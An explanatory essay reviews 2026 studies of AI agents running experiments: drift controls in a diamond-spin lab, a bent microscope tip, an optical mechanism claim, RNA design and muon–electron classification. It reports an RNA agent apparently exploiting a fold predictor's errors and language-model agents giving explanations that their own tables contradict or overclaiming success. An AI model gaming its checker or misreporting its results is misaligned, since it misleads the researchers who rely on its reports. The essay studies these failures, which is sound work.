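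GPT-5.4 had written down in advance what different outcomes would suggest. Higher yields with TEMPO would point to faster reuse of copper, and lower yields with fewer by-products would point to TEMPO catching radicals or inhibiting the catalyst. Yields rose and deboronation fell, which fits the first prediction best but does not rule out that TEMPO protected the boronic acid. Finding TEMPO attached to a ring fragment would show that radicals had formed, but not that the main reaction needed them. Albéniz, Espinet and colleagues showed in *A warning on the use of radical traps* that TEMPO can also react directly with palladium hydrides, so a positive radical test can mislead. Establishing the full mechanism takes more kinds of evidence. Vantourout, Miras and colleagues combined spectroscopy, crystal structures and computer modelling in *Spectroscopic studies of the Chan-Lam amination* to work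 out the mechanism for amines, including where the side reactions come from.

### The 79-fold gain in cloning

OpenAI had made a stronger claim about mechanism six months earlier. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes work with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio on molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA into a ring and put it into bacteria that copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes to the protocol, scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model. According to the announcement, GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x".

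Most of the gain came from a change in how the scientists handled the bacteria. They spun the cells down, removed half the liquid and remixed the cells before adding the DNA, which gave a 36-fold improvement. The new mechanism involves two added proteins, RecA and gp32, which improved the joining step 2.6-fold. Combining the two changes gave a 79-fold improvement, so the proteins roughly doubled what cell handling achieved alone.

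The initial screens measured each recipe only once. When the scientists retested the eight best joining reactions over a wider range of DNA dilutions, many showed smaller effects, as expected when a lab picks the highest of many noisy results. The protein recipe held up, and three independent experiments confirmed the final figures.

OpenAI's controls were good for showing that the proteins had an effect. The scientists ran the new protocol without RecA, and again without either protein, and both versions did worse than the full protocol, so the new heating steps are unlikely to be responsible for the gain. The announcement also reports that either protein alone did worse than the standard method. Together these results show that the gain depends on both proteins.

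OpenAI hypothesizes that gp32 straightens loose strands of DNA, then RecA displaces gp32 and helps each strand find its match. The experiments that removed a protein don't show that the proteins work this way, because removing a protein removes everything it does. The same results could come from some other joint effect on the DNA. A more specific test would use a version of RecA that binds DNA but cannot match sequences.

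OpenAI reports no comparable breakdown for the cell handling, which produced most of the improvement. The company suggests that the cells were exposed to more DNA and less of an inhibiting buffer. Spinning the cells down and mixing them back into all of their original liquid would show whether the spinning matters. Replacing the removed half of the liquid with fresh buffer would show whether the gain depends on a higher concentration of cells.

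A robot later repeated an early GPT-5 recipe alongside the standard method. The robot produced about a tenth as many colonies as people did, but the improvement was similar, at 2.13-fold for the robot and 2.39-fold for people. Whatever reduced the robot's counts affected both methods about equally, so it mostly cancelled out of the comparison. The test could not distinguish between mechanisms that would produce the same improvement.

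## Two instrument agents: a signal drift caught and a bent tip missed

The robot in the cloning study produced too few colonies with both methods, so the comparison still held. An instrument fault does more damage when it affects the two sides of a comparison differently, as a drifting signal did in an experiment at the Institute of Science Tokyo. The AI agents running that experiment refused to accept their own result. An agent running a microscope at Boston College also noticed that something was wrong, but it never worked out that the microscope's tip was bent.

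### Predicting how spins in diamond respond

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tokyo experiment, which used a diamond containing many nitrogen-vacancy centres, places where a nitrogen atom sits next to a missing carbon atom. Each centre has a spin, a magnetic property that microwave pulses can rotate. The centre's brightness under a green laser depends on the state of its spin.

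A microwave pulse doesn't act on every spin in the same way, because its strength and the spins' resonant frequencies vary across the diamond. The detector records only the spins' combined light. The agents asked how many pulse sequences they would have to measure as calibrations to predict the response to all the others. The pulses in these sequences differ only in phase, the point in the microwave's cycle at which the pulse starts. The agents proved that the minimum for sequences of up to *L* pulses is *L*² + 1 calibrations, or ten for up to three pulses. Their starting formula would have required 91. The proof assumes that each spin's errors stay the same throughout a sequence, so the agents still had to test the prediction on real spins.

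The laboratory divided the work among several AI models. Proposer agents suggested research questions, and an agent acting as principal investigator (PI) judged them, rejecting 75 in about 30 hours. A computational researcher checked the mathematics, an experimentalist wrote the control software and ran the instrument, and a manager passed documents between them. Independent reviewers read the final manuscript. Human researchers built the apparatus and set its safety limits. The PI never received the raw photon counts, so it had to rely on the experimentalist's reports.

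### A test that could separate the explanations

The agents' first design used nine three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones as calibrations. The agents would use these to predict the response to four other three-pulse sequences, the targets. They would fix the predictions before analysing the target data, so the targets served as a held-out check.

The PI rejected this design. The nine three-pulse sequences formed a complete grid of phases, and ordinary Fourier interpolation, which fits waves through measured points, could already calculate the four targets from that grid. Interpolation does not use the new law, so even perfect agreement with the data would not have favoured the law.

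The manager proposed a redesign instead of stopping. The new version kept the five shorter sequences but used only five three-pulse ones, too few for interpolation to determine the targets. The law could fill the gap with information from the shorter sequences. To compare the predictions, the agents combined the four target signals into a single contrast:

*S* = (−*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ − *T*₄) / 4

Background light adds the same amount to every target, so it cancels in the contrast. The law predicted a positive contrast, while two versions of interpolation predicted exactly zero, whatever the calibrations were.

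Before taking any data, the PI fixed the acceptance criteria, the conditions a result must meet to count as support. *S* had to be between 0.8*P* and 1.2*P*, where *P* is the contrast the law predicts, and each of the four targets had to lie within 0.3*P* of its own prediction. These ranges set ten limits, two for *S* and two for each target, and the result had to clear all of them by more than the statistical uncertainty.

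The experiment also had controls in which the true difference was zero. Shifting the phase of every pulse in a sequence by the same angle should leave the signal unchanged, because only phase differences matter. The agents compared six shifted versions of each sequence, and six of a single reference pulse. A third control compared a sequence with no pulses to a run with the microwaves disabled. Each control had a cutoff at which noise alone would cause a failure about once in 10,000 tries.

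A run could support the law, contradict it or be inconclusive. If any control failed, the run counted as inconclusive, however good or bad the predictions looked. The computational researcher tested this rule on 20,000 simulated runs for each of several cases, including one with a target programmed at the wrong phase.

### A successful run ruled inconclusive

The first main run lasted six hours and alternated between two control programs every ten minutes. Program A used phase shifts of 0°, 120° and 240°, and program B used 60°, 180° and 300°. The run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed both phase controls, so the PI ruled it inconclusive.

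The experimentalist then found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning, with a sudden 2.9% step at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. Mansouri and colleagues do not explain how the agents learned about the lights. The timing makes the lights a plausible cause of the step, and switching them off and on a few more times would test this. The lights cannot explain the slow rise before it.

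A run could meet the accuracy criteria and fail the phase controls because the controls were much more sensitive to drift. The accuracy criteria allowed errors of 20% or 30% of the predicted contrast, whereas the controls compared signals that should have been identical. Both programs also ran every pulse sequence, so a difference between the programs shifted the calibrations and targets by similar amounts.

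Someone who had seen the results could have used this argument to accept the run, and the conclusion would probably have been right, since the later run also agreed with the law. The agents rejected weak evidence for a claim that later held up, so the episode doesn't show that they would have stopped a false one. But even when a claim is false, a language model can produce a persuasive argument for ignoring a failed control. If the verdict for a failed control is fixed in advance, nobody has to judge how good the argument is.

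### Why alternating runs can still differ

Suppose a signal rises steadily by *r* per minute, and two programs take turns in blocks of *b* minutes, always in the order A, B, A, B. Each B block comes *b* minutes after the A block before it, so its average reading is higher by *r* × *b*. This is true of every pair, so over the whole run

average of B − average of A = *r* × *b*

The number of pairs does not appear in the formula, so a longer experiment does not shrink the difference, just as in the morning-and-afternoon example.

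A sudden step has a different effect, which depends on when it occurs. If it comes between an A block and the following B block, B gets one more block at the higher level than A does. With *n* blocks of each program, a step of size *s* then creates a difference of *s*/*n*. If the step comes between a B block and the next A block, both programs get the same number of high blocks and the difference is zero.

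The table applies this to a six-hour run. For simplicity, it spreads the 7.6% rise evenly over the run and treats the 2.9% step separately.

| Schedule | Difference from the steady rise | Largest difference from the step |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of A, then three hours of B | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 10-minute blocks, A B A B | 0.21% | 0.16% |
| 10-minute blocks, A B B A | none | 0.16% |
| 30-second blocks, A B A B | 0.011% | 0.008% |
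| 30-second blocks, random order within each pair | typically under 0.001%, either way | 0.008% |

Shorter blocks reduce both kinds of error in proportion to their length but require more switching. Random order lets the remaining differences cancel over many pairs. It also protects against a drift that repeats in time with the blocks, such as one from a heater that cycles every 20 minutes.

The order A B B A cancels a steady drift because the two programs then run at the same average time. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues used the same idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026). They scanned each microwave frequency range once upwards and once downwards, so that slow drift would be less likely to look like a resonance.

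The Tokyo detector registered about three million photons a second, so over several hours a difference of 0.2% can stand out clearly from the noise. The agents had originally proposed randomised 66-second cycles. The manager and the PI replaced these with the ten-minute blocks, so the agents had introduced the weakness that their controls later exposed.

### The revised protocol

The agents kept the acceptance criteria and changed how they collected the data. In a short first pilot, they alternated the programs every 30 seconds, but the phase controls still failed. For a second pilot, they put both sets of phases into one program, which added 60° to every pulse on alternate passes through the sequences, and the controls passed.

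The first pilot's failure suggests that slow drift may not have been the only problem. Blocks of 30 seconds should have cut its effect by a factor of 20 compared with ten-minute blocks, and a short pilot can detect only fairly large differences. The two programs themselves may have produced slightly different signals. Shorter blocks and random order could not remove such a difference, because it would be present regardless of when each program ran. Using a single program removes it along with most of the drift.

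The final run had 720 blocks of 30 seconds, arranged in 120 randomised groups of six. The agents used three different orders for the pulse sequences and let the equipment warm up for at least 20 minutes. The protocol flagged any step in the signal larger than both 1% and six standard errors. A preliminary check of the controls produced an undefined standard error because a number had grown too large for its 32-bit format. The experimentalist corrected the calculation and reanalysed the same data against the same cutoff.

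The run passed all ten accuracy criteria and every control. The measured contrast was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot, compared with predictions of 39.7 ± 1.3 from the law and zero from interpolation. The agents had locked the predictions after collecting the data but before calculating any target average.

This is strong evidence against the two interpolation methods, and fairly good evidence that the law works for these four targets in this diamond. It does not cover longer sequences, for which the formula requires more calibrations. The same apparatus produced both runs, so another laboratory would still need to check for errors common to both.

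### A tip that nobody can see

A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip so close to a surface that electrons can cross the gap. This current changes steeply with distance, and the microscope uses it to map the surface as the tip moves across. The images can show individual atoms, but only if the last few atoms of the tip form a single, stable point. A tip with two points can make every feature appear twice, and a loose cluster of atoms at the end of the tip leaves streaks.

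The arrangement of those last atoms is a *hidden state*, which affects the measurements but is not reported by the instrument. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with public states, such as the voltage and the scan area, which the software can read directly. Operators already have some hidden states in mind and can look for them, but others are faults that nobody has considered until the measurements stop making sense.

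Researchers repair a poor tip by sending a voltage pulse through it or pressing it gently into the surface, then take another image. They cannot predict the result. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, an agent applied two identical pulses, each of 5 volts for a thousandth of a second. The first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it.

The team at Boston College connected language models to the microscope through Quailbot, software that sends back relevant readings and images after each action. A human expert first taught the agent the usual techniques and how to tell surface dirt from a bad tip. The agent then had to prepare tungsten tips that could resolve the atoms of an iron telluride crystal at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero.

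Two runs succeeded with no human help after the opening instructions. In the first, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes. It changed its plan both times an image contradicted what it expected of the surface. In the second, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 116 minutes with a different tip, even though the motor that moves the tip over long distances had jammed. The prompt mentioned the jam, and Claude moved in small steps and checked the result of each.

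After each run, a human expert inspected the raw images, and the team calculated how far the peaks from the regular atomic lattice stood out from the background:

score = (average height of the four lattice peaks − background) / typical variation in the background

The score rose from 20.7 to 295.4 in the first run and ended at 79.5 in the second. An overseer can't pass or fail a tip on the score alone, because a low-contrast image may still show every atom clearly. But the score gave the overseer something to check besides the agent's own report that the tip was ready.

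### The bent tip and the jammed motor

In another test, the operator bent a tungsten tip on purpose and loaded it into the microscope without telling the agent. The agent soon reported that it could see the atomic lattice. The operator looked at the image and rejected the claim. After more work, the agent obtained a stable tip on a clean part of the surface, but it still could not resolve the atoms.

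The current also kept jumping to 3 nanoamperes, which usually means the tip has touched something. The images showed a few specks of debris, but the jumps occurred over smooth areas. The agent noticed this mismatch and suggested that a second point on the tip was carrying current. It tried all its conditioning techniques, then stopped without proposing that the tip was bent.

The agent's explanation may have been partly right, since a bent wire could bring another part of the metal close to the surface. But conditioning can sometimes remove an extra point, while a bent tip generally has to be taken out of the microscope. The operator, who knew that the tip was bent, also tried to condition it and failed to resolve the full lattice.

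The jammed motor misled an agent in a different way. In the run where the jam first appeared, nobody told the agent about it. When moving the tip did not have the expected effect, the agent guessed that the tip had left the crystal and was now over the glue holding the crystal in place, so it ordered longer moves. It later realised that the log recorded how many steps it had ordered, not how far the tip had travelled.

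The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy. The software could have changed this voltage, but the team had blocked the agent from doing so for safety. The agent ordered three more moves of 2,000 steps each. The team later compared the positions of defects in the images and found that the tip had moved only 6.5 nanometres, about a thousandth of a nanometre per step. The agent eventually produced a tip that passed the expert's inspection.

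GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, knew about the jam and received the same opening prompt as Claude Opus 5, but it kept ordering moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps and never prepared a usable tip.

In another run with a fresh, straight tip, the agent worked for 222 minutes without finding a clean area and recommended replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead manually turned the sample holder 120 degrees, which exposed a new part of the surface. The agent finished 29 minutes later after one gentle treatment of the tip. This suggests that the tip had been nearly good enough and that the agent had mistaken a problem with the surface for a problem with the tip. Either can cause a poor image, so the best way to find out which is responsible is to change one and keep the other.

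### Could the agent have known?

Cheng and colleagues caution that the bent-tip run does not prove that the available data could have identified the fault. Bayes' rule makes the difficulty clearer. For two explanations, a bent tip and a second point on a straight one,

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if bent / probability of the data if there is a second point)

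If both would produce the same images and currents, the ratio in brackets is 1, and analyzing them cannot change the odds. The A-Lab had this problem with ordered and disordered compounds whose X-ray patterns were nearly identical. The operator avoided it because they had information from outside the microscope's software, and an optical photograph shows the bend plainly.

The agent could still have done better by listing a bent tip as a possibility and asking someone to look. Cheng and colleagues note that it relied on explanations learned from its human teacher, such as multiple points and surface dirt. An explanation missing from the list effectively starts with odds of zero, so the agent would overlook even good evidence for it.

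The jam was probably easier to identify from the data. If the same defects appear in slightly shifted positions after thousands of steps, the tip has hardly moved. An agent could run this check after every long move without a new sensor. For the agent to detect a bent tip before starting, the laboratory would need to give it a photograph of each tip.

### A mechanism claim from an optical laboratory

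In April 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China made a bolder claim. *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* reports that an AI system, the Qiushi Discovery Engine, discovered a physical mechanism and confirmed it by experiment. The system started with only a broad theme, optical computing for AI, and worked for about 21.5 hours.

The proposed mechanism, optical bilinear interaction, uses light to compare two inputs. The apparatus encodes each input in the shape of a laser field, combines the two fields and sends them through a diffuser that scrambles them. A camera then measures the intensity, which is the square of the combined field. If the fields at one pixel have strengths *E*₁ and *E*₂, then

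intensity = *E*₁² + *E*₂² + 2*E*₁*E*₂ cos(*θ* + *φ*)

where *θ* depends on the inputs and *φ* is a phase that the laboratory controls. Only the last term depends on both inputs together. To isolate it, the system measured the intensity at four values of *φ*. With settings of 0° and 180°, for example, the last term changes sign while the first two stay the same, so subtracting one reading from the other leaves 4*E*₁*E*₂ cos *θ*. The system also subtracted a blank to remove background.

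The first test used exclusive or (XOR), a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. This is a good control because it rules out a large class of artifacts, those in which the signal is only the sum of a part *f* that depends on the first input and a part *g* that depends on the second. With such a signal, the two matching pairs and the two differing pairs would have the same total, *f*(0) + *g*(0) + *f*(1) + *g*(1), so no cutoff could put both matching pairs on one side and both differing pairs on the other. A linear readout of the measured signal did separate them, so the signal must have contained something that depended on both inputs together.

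A second test used eight inputs whose meanings fell into categories. The optical signal preserved the identity of each pair, whether its members belonged to the same category, and which categories they came from. Two comparison methods, joining the inputs and combining intensities digitally, each failed to preserve one of these three properties.

Interference between light fields is well-established physics, so there is little doubt that the last term in the equation exists. The two tests support the claim that the apparatus can measure that term well enough to use it, but they do not by themselves rule out other ways the inputs could affect each other, such as crosstalk in the device that shapes the light. If the two fields could no longer interfere, a signal caused by interference should disappear, but one caused by crosstalk might remain. The claim that nobody had reported the mechanism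 before depends on a literature search, and the suggestion that it could lead to fast, energy-efficient hardware needs a comparison with existing computers.

The Qiushi system includes an agent, the Critical Reviewer, that looks for weaknesses in the evidence. In an earlier study on the same apparatus, it decided that a successful focusing experiment did not support a stronger claim about reconstructing images. The system ran another experiment, got a negative result and limited its conclusion accordingly. This suggests that the reviewer can restrain a claim, but it is part of the same system and works with evidence the other agents gathered.

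The result has less support from outside the team. In July, China Daily's *Zhejiang University unveils Qiushi Engine in bid to extend AI beyond research* (2026) reported the team's view that humans remain responsible for reviewing the evidence and validating conclusions. In August, *求是引擎* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported that the optical-computing result and others had passed several rounds of internal checks. No other laboratory appears to have published a replication. Replication matters more than usual here because the mechanism claim came from a single apparatus, and another laboratory could test it with a laser, a light modulator and a camera.

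### Why the drift was easier to catch

Both the Tokyo and the Boston agents detected that something was wrong. In Tokyo, the phase controls should have shown no difference. In Boston, the iron telluride lattice was a positive control, because a good tip should have resolved it. The failure to resolve it revealed a problem, but not whether the tip, the surface or the motor had caused it.

The Tokyo agents also had a record of the signal over time, which made the drift visible. More importantly, they did not need to know its cause, because interleaving the measurements works against any slow change, including changes from room lights or a warming laser. In Boston, the right remedy depended on the fault and could be replacing a bent tip, moving away from a dirty surface or applying more voltage to a jammed motor. Even with the right diagnosis, the agent could not have carried out some of these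 remedies.

A rule fixed in advance is most useful when it covers a mistake the agent is likely to make. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that measures very thin electronic devices at low temperatures. In one session, the agent was looking for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance. It stopped searching just short of the settings where the resistance began to vanish and concluded that the device did not superconduct. It found the effect after a single message from the operator pointing out that part of the range remained. The team then added a rule to its written guidance requiring the agent to cover the whole accessible range before drawing a negative conclusion.

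The same study suggests that such rules can limit the damage from a wrong explanation. In all five sessions on a four-layer graphene device, the agents misread a pair of resistance peaks as evidence of two different regions in the device. The guidance did not mention these peaks, but it specified which evidence to use to determine how the layers were stacked. All three sessions with the guidance reached the same answer as a human expert. One of the two sessions without it used a misread peak to rule out the correct stacking.

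### What so few cases can show

One success and one failure are weak evidence of how often agents catch confounders. An agent that catches only 5% of them has a 1 in 20 chance of catching the first one it meets, which is also the chance that an agent that catches 95% will miss it. If the Tokyo and Boston systems each caught half of all such faults, this exact outcome would occur a quarter of the time. The systems also differed in their models, instruments, human training and faults, so the comparison cannot show that having a separate PI agent made the difference.

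Gomez and colleagues ran a more careful trial, in which a human expert's conclusions stayed sealed until the agent had finished. The protocol required them to publish every session, so they couldn't report only the good ones. The agent agreed with the expert on both devices. Random guessing would have matched both about one time in six, because the first device had two possible stacking orders and the second had three. Both devices had the more stable type of stacking, so an agent that always gave that answer would have scored just as well. A stronger trial would include devices with the less stable type.

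Repeating the same decision many times gives a better estimate of how reliably a model recognises an error. At MIT, Isogawa and colleagues' agent had missed a calibration error until a human suggested it. When they replayed that project from saved records, the best of their settings identified the error in 55 of 100 attempts, so with that setting the agent could have either caught or missed it the first time. Each replay tests only one particular error from one set of records, so a bent tip or a drifting signal would need a replay of its own.

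## Agents that explain their results by the wrong mechanism

Testing each rival explanation for why TEMPO improves the Chan–Lam coupling would take new laboratory work. Such tests are much easier on a computer. In one 2026 study, researchers could change each suspected cause in their software and rerun it. In another, AI agents gave explanations that the numbers in their own tables contradicted.

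### Designing RNA to fold into a chosen shape

RNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, the bases A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself because A pairs with U and G pairs with C. In the design task, a program receives a list of positions that should pair and must find a sequence that folds that way. The difficult targets are pseudoknots, in which pairs cross. For example, position 1 might pair with position 10 while position 5 pairs with position 15.

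In *Auditing Discovery Claims*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited their own RNA design agent, a search program rather than a language model. They made no RNA and relied on three programs that predict how a sequence folds: pKiss, ProbKnot and ShapeKnots. The agent proposed a sequence, ran pKiss on it, changed some bases and tried again. According to pKiss, it solved 43 of 60 pseudoknots. ProbKnot, a *held-out predictor* that the agent could not use while producing its designs, confirmed only two of the 43. Only one design passed all three predictors.

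Even most of the 43 successes needed little skill. For each target, the team generated 60 random sequences whose bases could form the right pairs. For 30 of the 43 solved targets, at least one of these random sequences also passed pKiss.

The drop from 43 to one probably exaggerates the problem, because the predictors miss many real pseudoknots. When the team tested them on 80 natural RNAs with known pseudoknots, pKiss found 20% of them, ShapeKnots 11% and ProbKnot 4%. All three succeeded on only one RNA, so a good design could easily fail.

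A paired test deals with this better. DesiRNA, an existing design program, looks for sequences with a low predicted folding energy and does not use pKiss. Its designs passed pKiss on exactly the same 43 targets. ProbKnot confirmed 26 of DesiRNA's designs and two of the agent's, with one target in common. That leaves 25 targets where only DesiRNA succeeded and one where only the agent did. If each of these 26 targets had been equally likely to favour either program, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

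2 × (1 + 26) / 2²⁶ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

The targets and the predictor were the same for both programs, so neither hard targets nor a strict predictor can explain the gap. The gap probably arose because the agent had learned to exploit pKiss's errors, but Chen and colleagues call the result an association because the two programs differ in other ways. DesiRNA's advantage also disappeared with ShapeKnots, which confirmed one of DesiRNA's designs and three of the agent's.

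### Testing a suspected cause by changing it

The team also had six language models write design programs. Two of these programs, by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, ran without timing out, and the team compared them with a new version of its own program. All three programs optimised for both pKiss and ProbKnot, which left ShapeKnots as the held-out predictor. In 951 matched cases where both sides' designs satisfied those two predictors, ShapeKnots confirmed 29.3% of the AI-written programs' designs and 9.5% of the team's.

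Those 951 cases were repeated runs on no more than 60 targets. A test that treats the runs as independent gives a p-value of 5 × 10⁻³⁷, while one that groups them by target gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is still convincing, at least for these two programs. The next step was to find its cause.

Chen and colleagues used a two-stage test. They first looked for a property that differed between the two sets of designs and predicted which of their own designs ShapeKnots would confirm. Many researchers would stop there and call that property the mechanism. In the second stage, the team changed its program to give its designs more of the property, checked that the property had changed, and measured the confirmation rate again. A suspected cause passed only if the rate rose and the program still solved about as many targets. The number of targets mattered because the rate could also have risen if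 the program had stopped solving the harder ones.

The table lists four plausible explanations that controls overturned. The researchers thought of them, but an agent explaining its own success could make the same mistakes.

| Suspected cause | Evidence in its favour | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer decoys (stretches of RNA that could pair with the wrong part of the pseudoknot) | 0.003 per design in the AI-written programs and 0.060 in the team's (p = 0.0002), and decoys predicted confirmation (p = 0.003) | Choose bases that avoid decoys | Confirmation rate went from 10.8% to 9.0% |
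| A stronger preference for a single fold | A gap of 0.466 between the two distributions, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap | Favour designs with a stronger preference | Rate went from 10.8% to 9.9% |
| Differences in six properties of the designs | All six were statistically significant | Run the same comparison on the share of G and C | That share differed too, even after a first attempt to equalise it |
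| More searching | The AI-written code requested 15 × 3,000 steps and the team's 6 × 800 | Count the actual calls to pKiss | About 28 and 13 per target for the AI-written programs and 128 for the team's |

The team's first attempt to remove decoys left their number unchanged, so the team put the result down to a bug and didn't count it as evidence. The second attempt cut the number of designs with decoys from 12 to six. Simple arithmetic could already have ruled out decoys as the whole explanation. ShapeKnots confirmed 20 of the roughly 185 designs from the team's program. Even if it had also confirmed all 12 designs with decoys after the decoys were removed, the rate would have risen only to 17%, well below the 30% for the AI-written programs. The small p-values showed that the effect of decoys was statistically significant, but they didn't show that there were enough decoys to matter in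 practice.

The single-fold explanation was more plausible, because an RNA molecule keeps shifting between folds and different predictors should agree more easily about a sequence that strongly prefers one of them. The team's change closed 60% of the gap in how strongly sequences preferred one fold. But in the cases that both versions of the program solved, ShapeKnots confirmed seven designs it had previously rejected and rejected seven it had previously confirmed, so the total number confirmed did not change.

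The share of G and C served as a negative control. G–C pairs bind more strongly than A–U pairs, so this share affects almost everything about how RNA folds. Proper matching of the designs should have left no difference in the share. Sorting the designs into ten groups was too crude, but pairing designs whose shares were within one percentage point of each other left no detectable difference (p = 0.98). The single-fold difference remained after this matching, so the team went on to test it.

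An overseer needs a log of what a program did as well as its source code. The source code alone would not show how many pKiss calls the AI-written programs made, because a 20-second limit per target stopped them long before they could use all the steps they requested. When the team limited its own program to 26 calls per target, that program's confirmation rate was 10.7%, compared with 36.7% for the Gemini program, which made about the same number.

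None of the seven explanations the team tested reproduced the advantage, and its cause is still unknown. The tests cannot rule out small contributions. For the single-fold change, for example, the 95% interval for the confirmation rate runs from 4.3% to 16.7%. The team also changed only one property at a time, so the tests would miss any effect that requires two properties together.

### How independent was the held-out predictor?

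Chen and colleagues admit that all three predictors share assumptions about how strongly neighbouring base pairs bind. On the natural RNAs, the agreement between pKiss and ShapeKnots was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. ShapeKnots was held out from the design programs, but it may still make some of the same errors as pKiss. The team says it most needs to run a test with a different kind of predictor.

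The team also has no timestamped preregistration, so readers must trust that it fixed the rules in advance. This is not a serious problem for the rejected explanations, since the team wanted to find a mechanism and had little reason to reject its own candidates. It matters more for the claim that the AI-written programs did better, because the team left out four of the six programs and had some freedom in how to make the comparison.

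Laboratory tests can avoid the predictors' shared errors. Townley, Kladwang and colleagues (2026), in *De novo design of RNA pseudoknots with deep learning*, report a competition in which AI methods and experienced players of the design game Eterna designed RNA for 57 pseudoknot targets. The researchers made the RNA and treated it with a chemical that reacts mainly with unpaired bases. By this measure, both groups solved over 95% of the targets.

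A base can also fail to react because it has paired with the wrong partner. For 20 targets, the researchers therefore changed one base of each intended pair, which should break the pair, and then changed its partner to match, which should restore it. For 17 of the 20, at least one design passed this test on every group of pairs. For another target, the data from the best-scoring AI design fitted a different structure better than the intended one. Electron microscopy showed that all the intended groups of pairs had formed in one design, but that one group joined two separate molecules.

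Many of the AI methods used RNet, a predictor trained on chemical measurements of about a million RNAs. RNet might be the different kind of predictor that Chen and colleagues need, as long as the design programs don't also optimise against it.

### Telling muons from electrons

Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied explanations that agents produced themselves. The agents ran a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. A muon crosses the ice in a long, straight line, whereas an electron sets off a compact shower of particles. Both produce light. The agents had to find out whether photon arrival times at one detector could distinguish the two particles when they passed 10 to 25 metres away.

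The share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first one can distinguish the two particles. At 10 and 20 metres, this share is about twice as high for muons, because light from one short stretch of the track arrives almost together. The standard deviation of the arrival times is less reliable, because it is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres.

Eulig ran 28 episodes under four sets of instructions. The table counts those in which the agent's data supported its result, but the agent either gave an explanation that contradicted the data or claimed that its explanation covered conditions where it failed.

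| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps, including self-criticism | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The working measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A partly false hint supplied | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The totals are 4 of 20 and 3 of 8. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for the Gemini models. The full paper counts one Gemini episode as an ordinary failure because its result did not hold up either, which probably accounts for the difference.

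In the three open-question cases, the hidden confounder was the number of photons. The agents calculated the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so they concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. But a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event only 14. If every photon, from either particle, had a 1% chance of arriving very late, at least one late photon would stretch the time range in 68% of electron events and 13% of muon events, and nearly all the other photons in those events would fall into the first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons, the difference disappeared. The agents could have tested for this at 10 metres by randomly discarding photons until both kinds of event had the same number.

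### One episode in detail

Episode 19 used the partly false hint, which said electrons produce more early light. The agent measured the share of photons in the first nanosecond, found it was higher for muons, and correctly rejected the hint. It then chose the standard deviation as its best measure anyway. It explained that light from different parts of the muon's track gives "a 10–15 ns intrinsic arrival-time spread", which should make muon events wider at every distance.

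The agent's explanation predicted that the difference between muons and electrons would be largest at 10 metres, but its own table showed nearly equal standard deviations there, 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early-light measure as unreliable in direction, although the table showed a higher share for muons at all three distances (36.5% against 17.0%, 36.5% against 20.0%, and 36.3% against 33.8%). The result still looked right because the standard deviation did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres.

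Eulig also counts the 10 to 15 nanosecond figure as a contradiction, but this is less certain because the agent may have meant the full range of arrival times. An even spread over 15 nanoseconds has a standard deviation of only about 4.3 nanoseconds.

With the same hint, Gemini 2.5 Flash also claimed that the muon's long track makes the arrival times more spread out. Its standard deviations were 8.30 nanoseconds for muons and 6.90 for electrons at 10 metres, and 12.32 and 5.94 at 20 metres. At 25 metres the order reversed, to 8.04 and 8.89, which contradicted the claim. The agent attributed the reversal to "increased photon scattering" and still called the measure "a robust indicator".

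### Should mechanism have its own score?

Eulig proposes scoring outcome, mechanism and honesty separately, where honesty includes stating limits and revising beliefs when the evidence contradicts them. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) provides evidence for separating outcome from mechanism. An agent studied simulated worlds, most with altered laws of physics, such as gravity that weakens with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2. The outcomes of the 20 trials with readable answers were as follows.

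| | Right law | Wrong law |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions | 4 | 6 |
| Poor predictions | 3 | 7 |

Scoring the agents on prediction alone would have given the wrong verdict on the mechanism in nine of the 20 trials. In one trial about drag, the agent's own analysis suggested that drag rose with speed to the power of 1.54, close to the true value of 1.6. The agent chose the familiar linear law because it was simpler, and that law passed the prediction tests. These are early results, since Chauhan had attempted only 23 of the 60 planned trials.

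*EurekaBench* (2026), another test of scientific agents, similarly found that agents were better at optimising a task than at running experiments to resolve scientific uncertainty. On two simulated systems, their explanations improved when the task listed the questions to answer.

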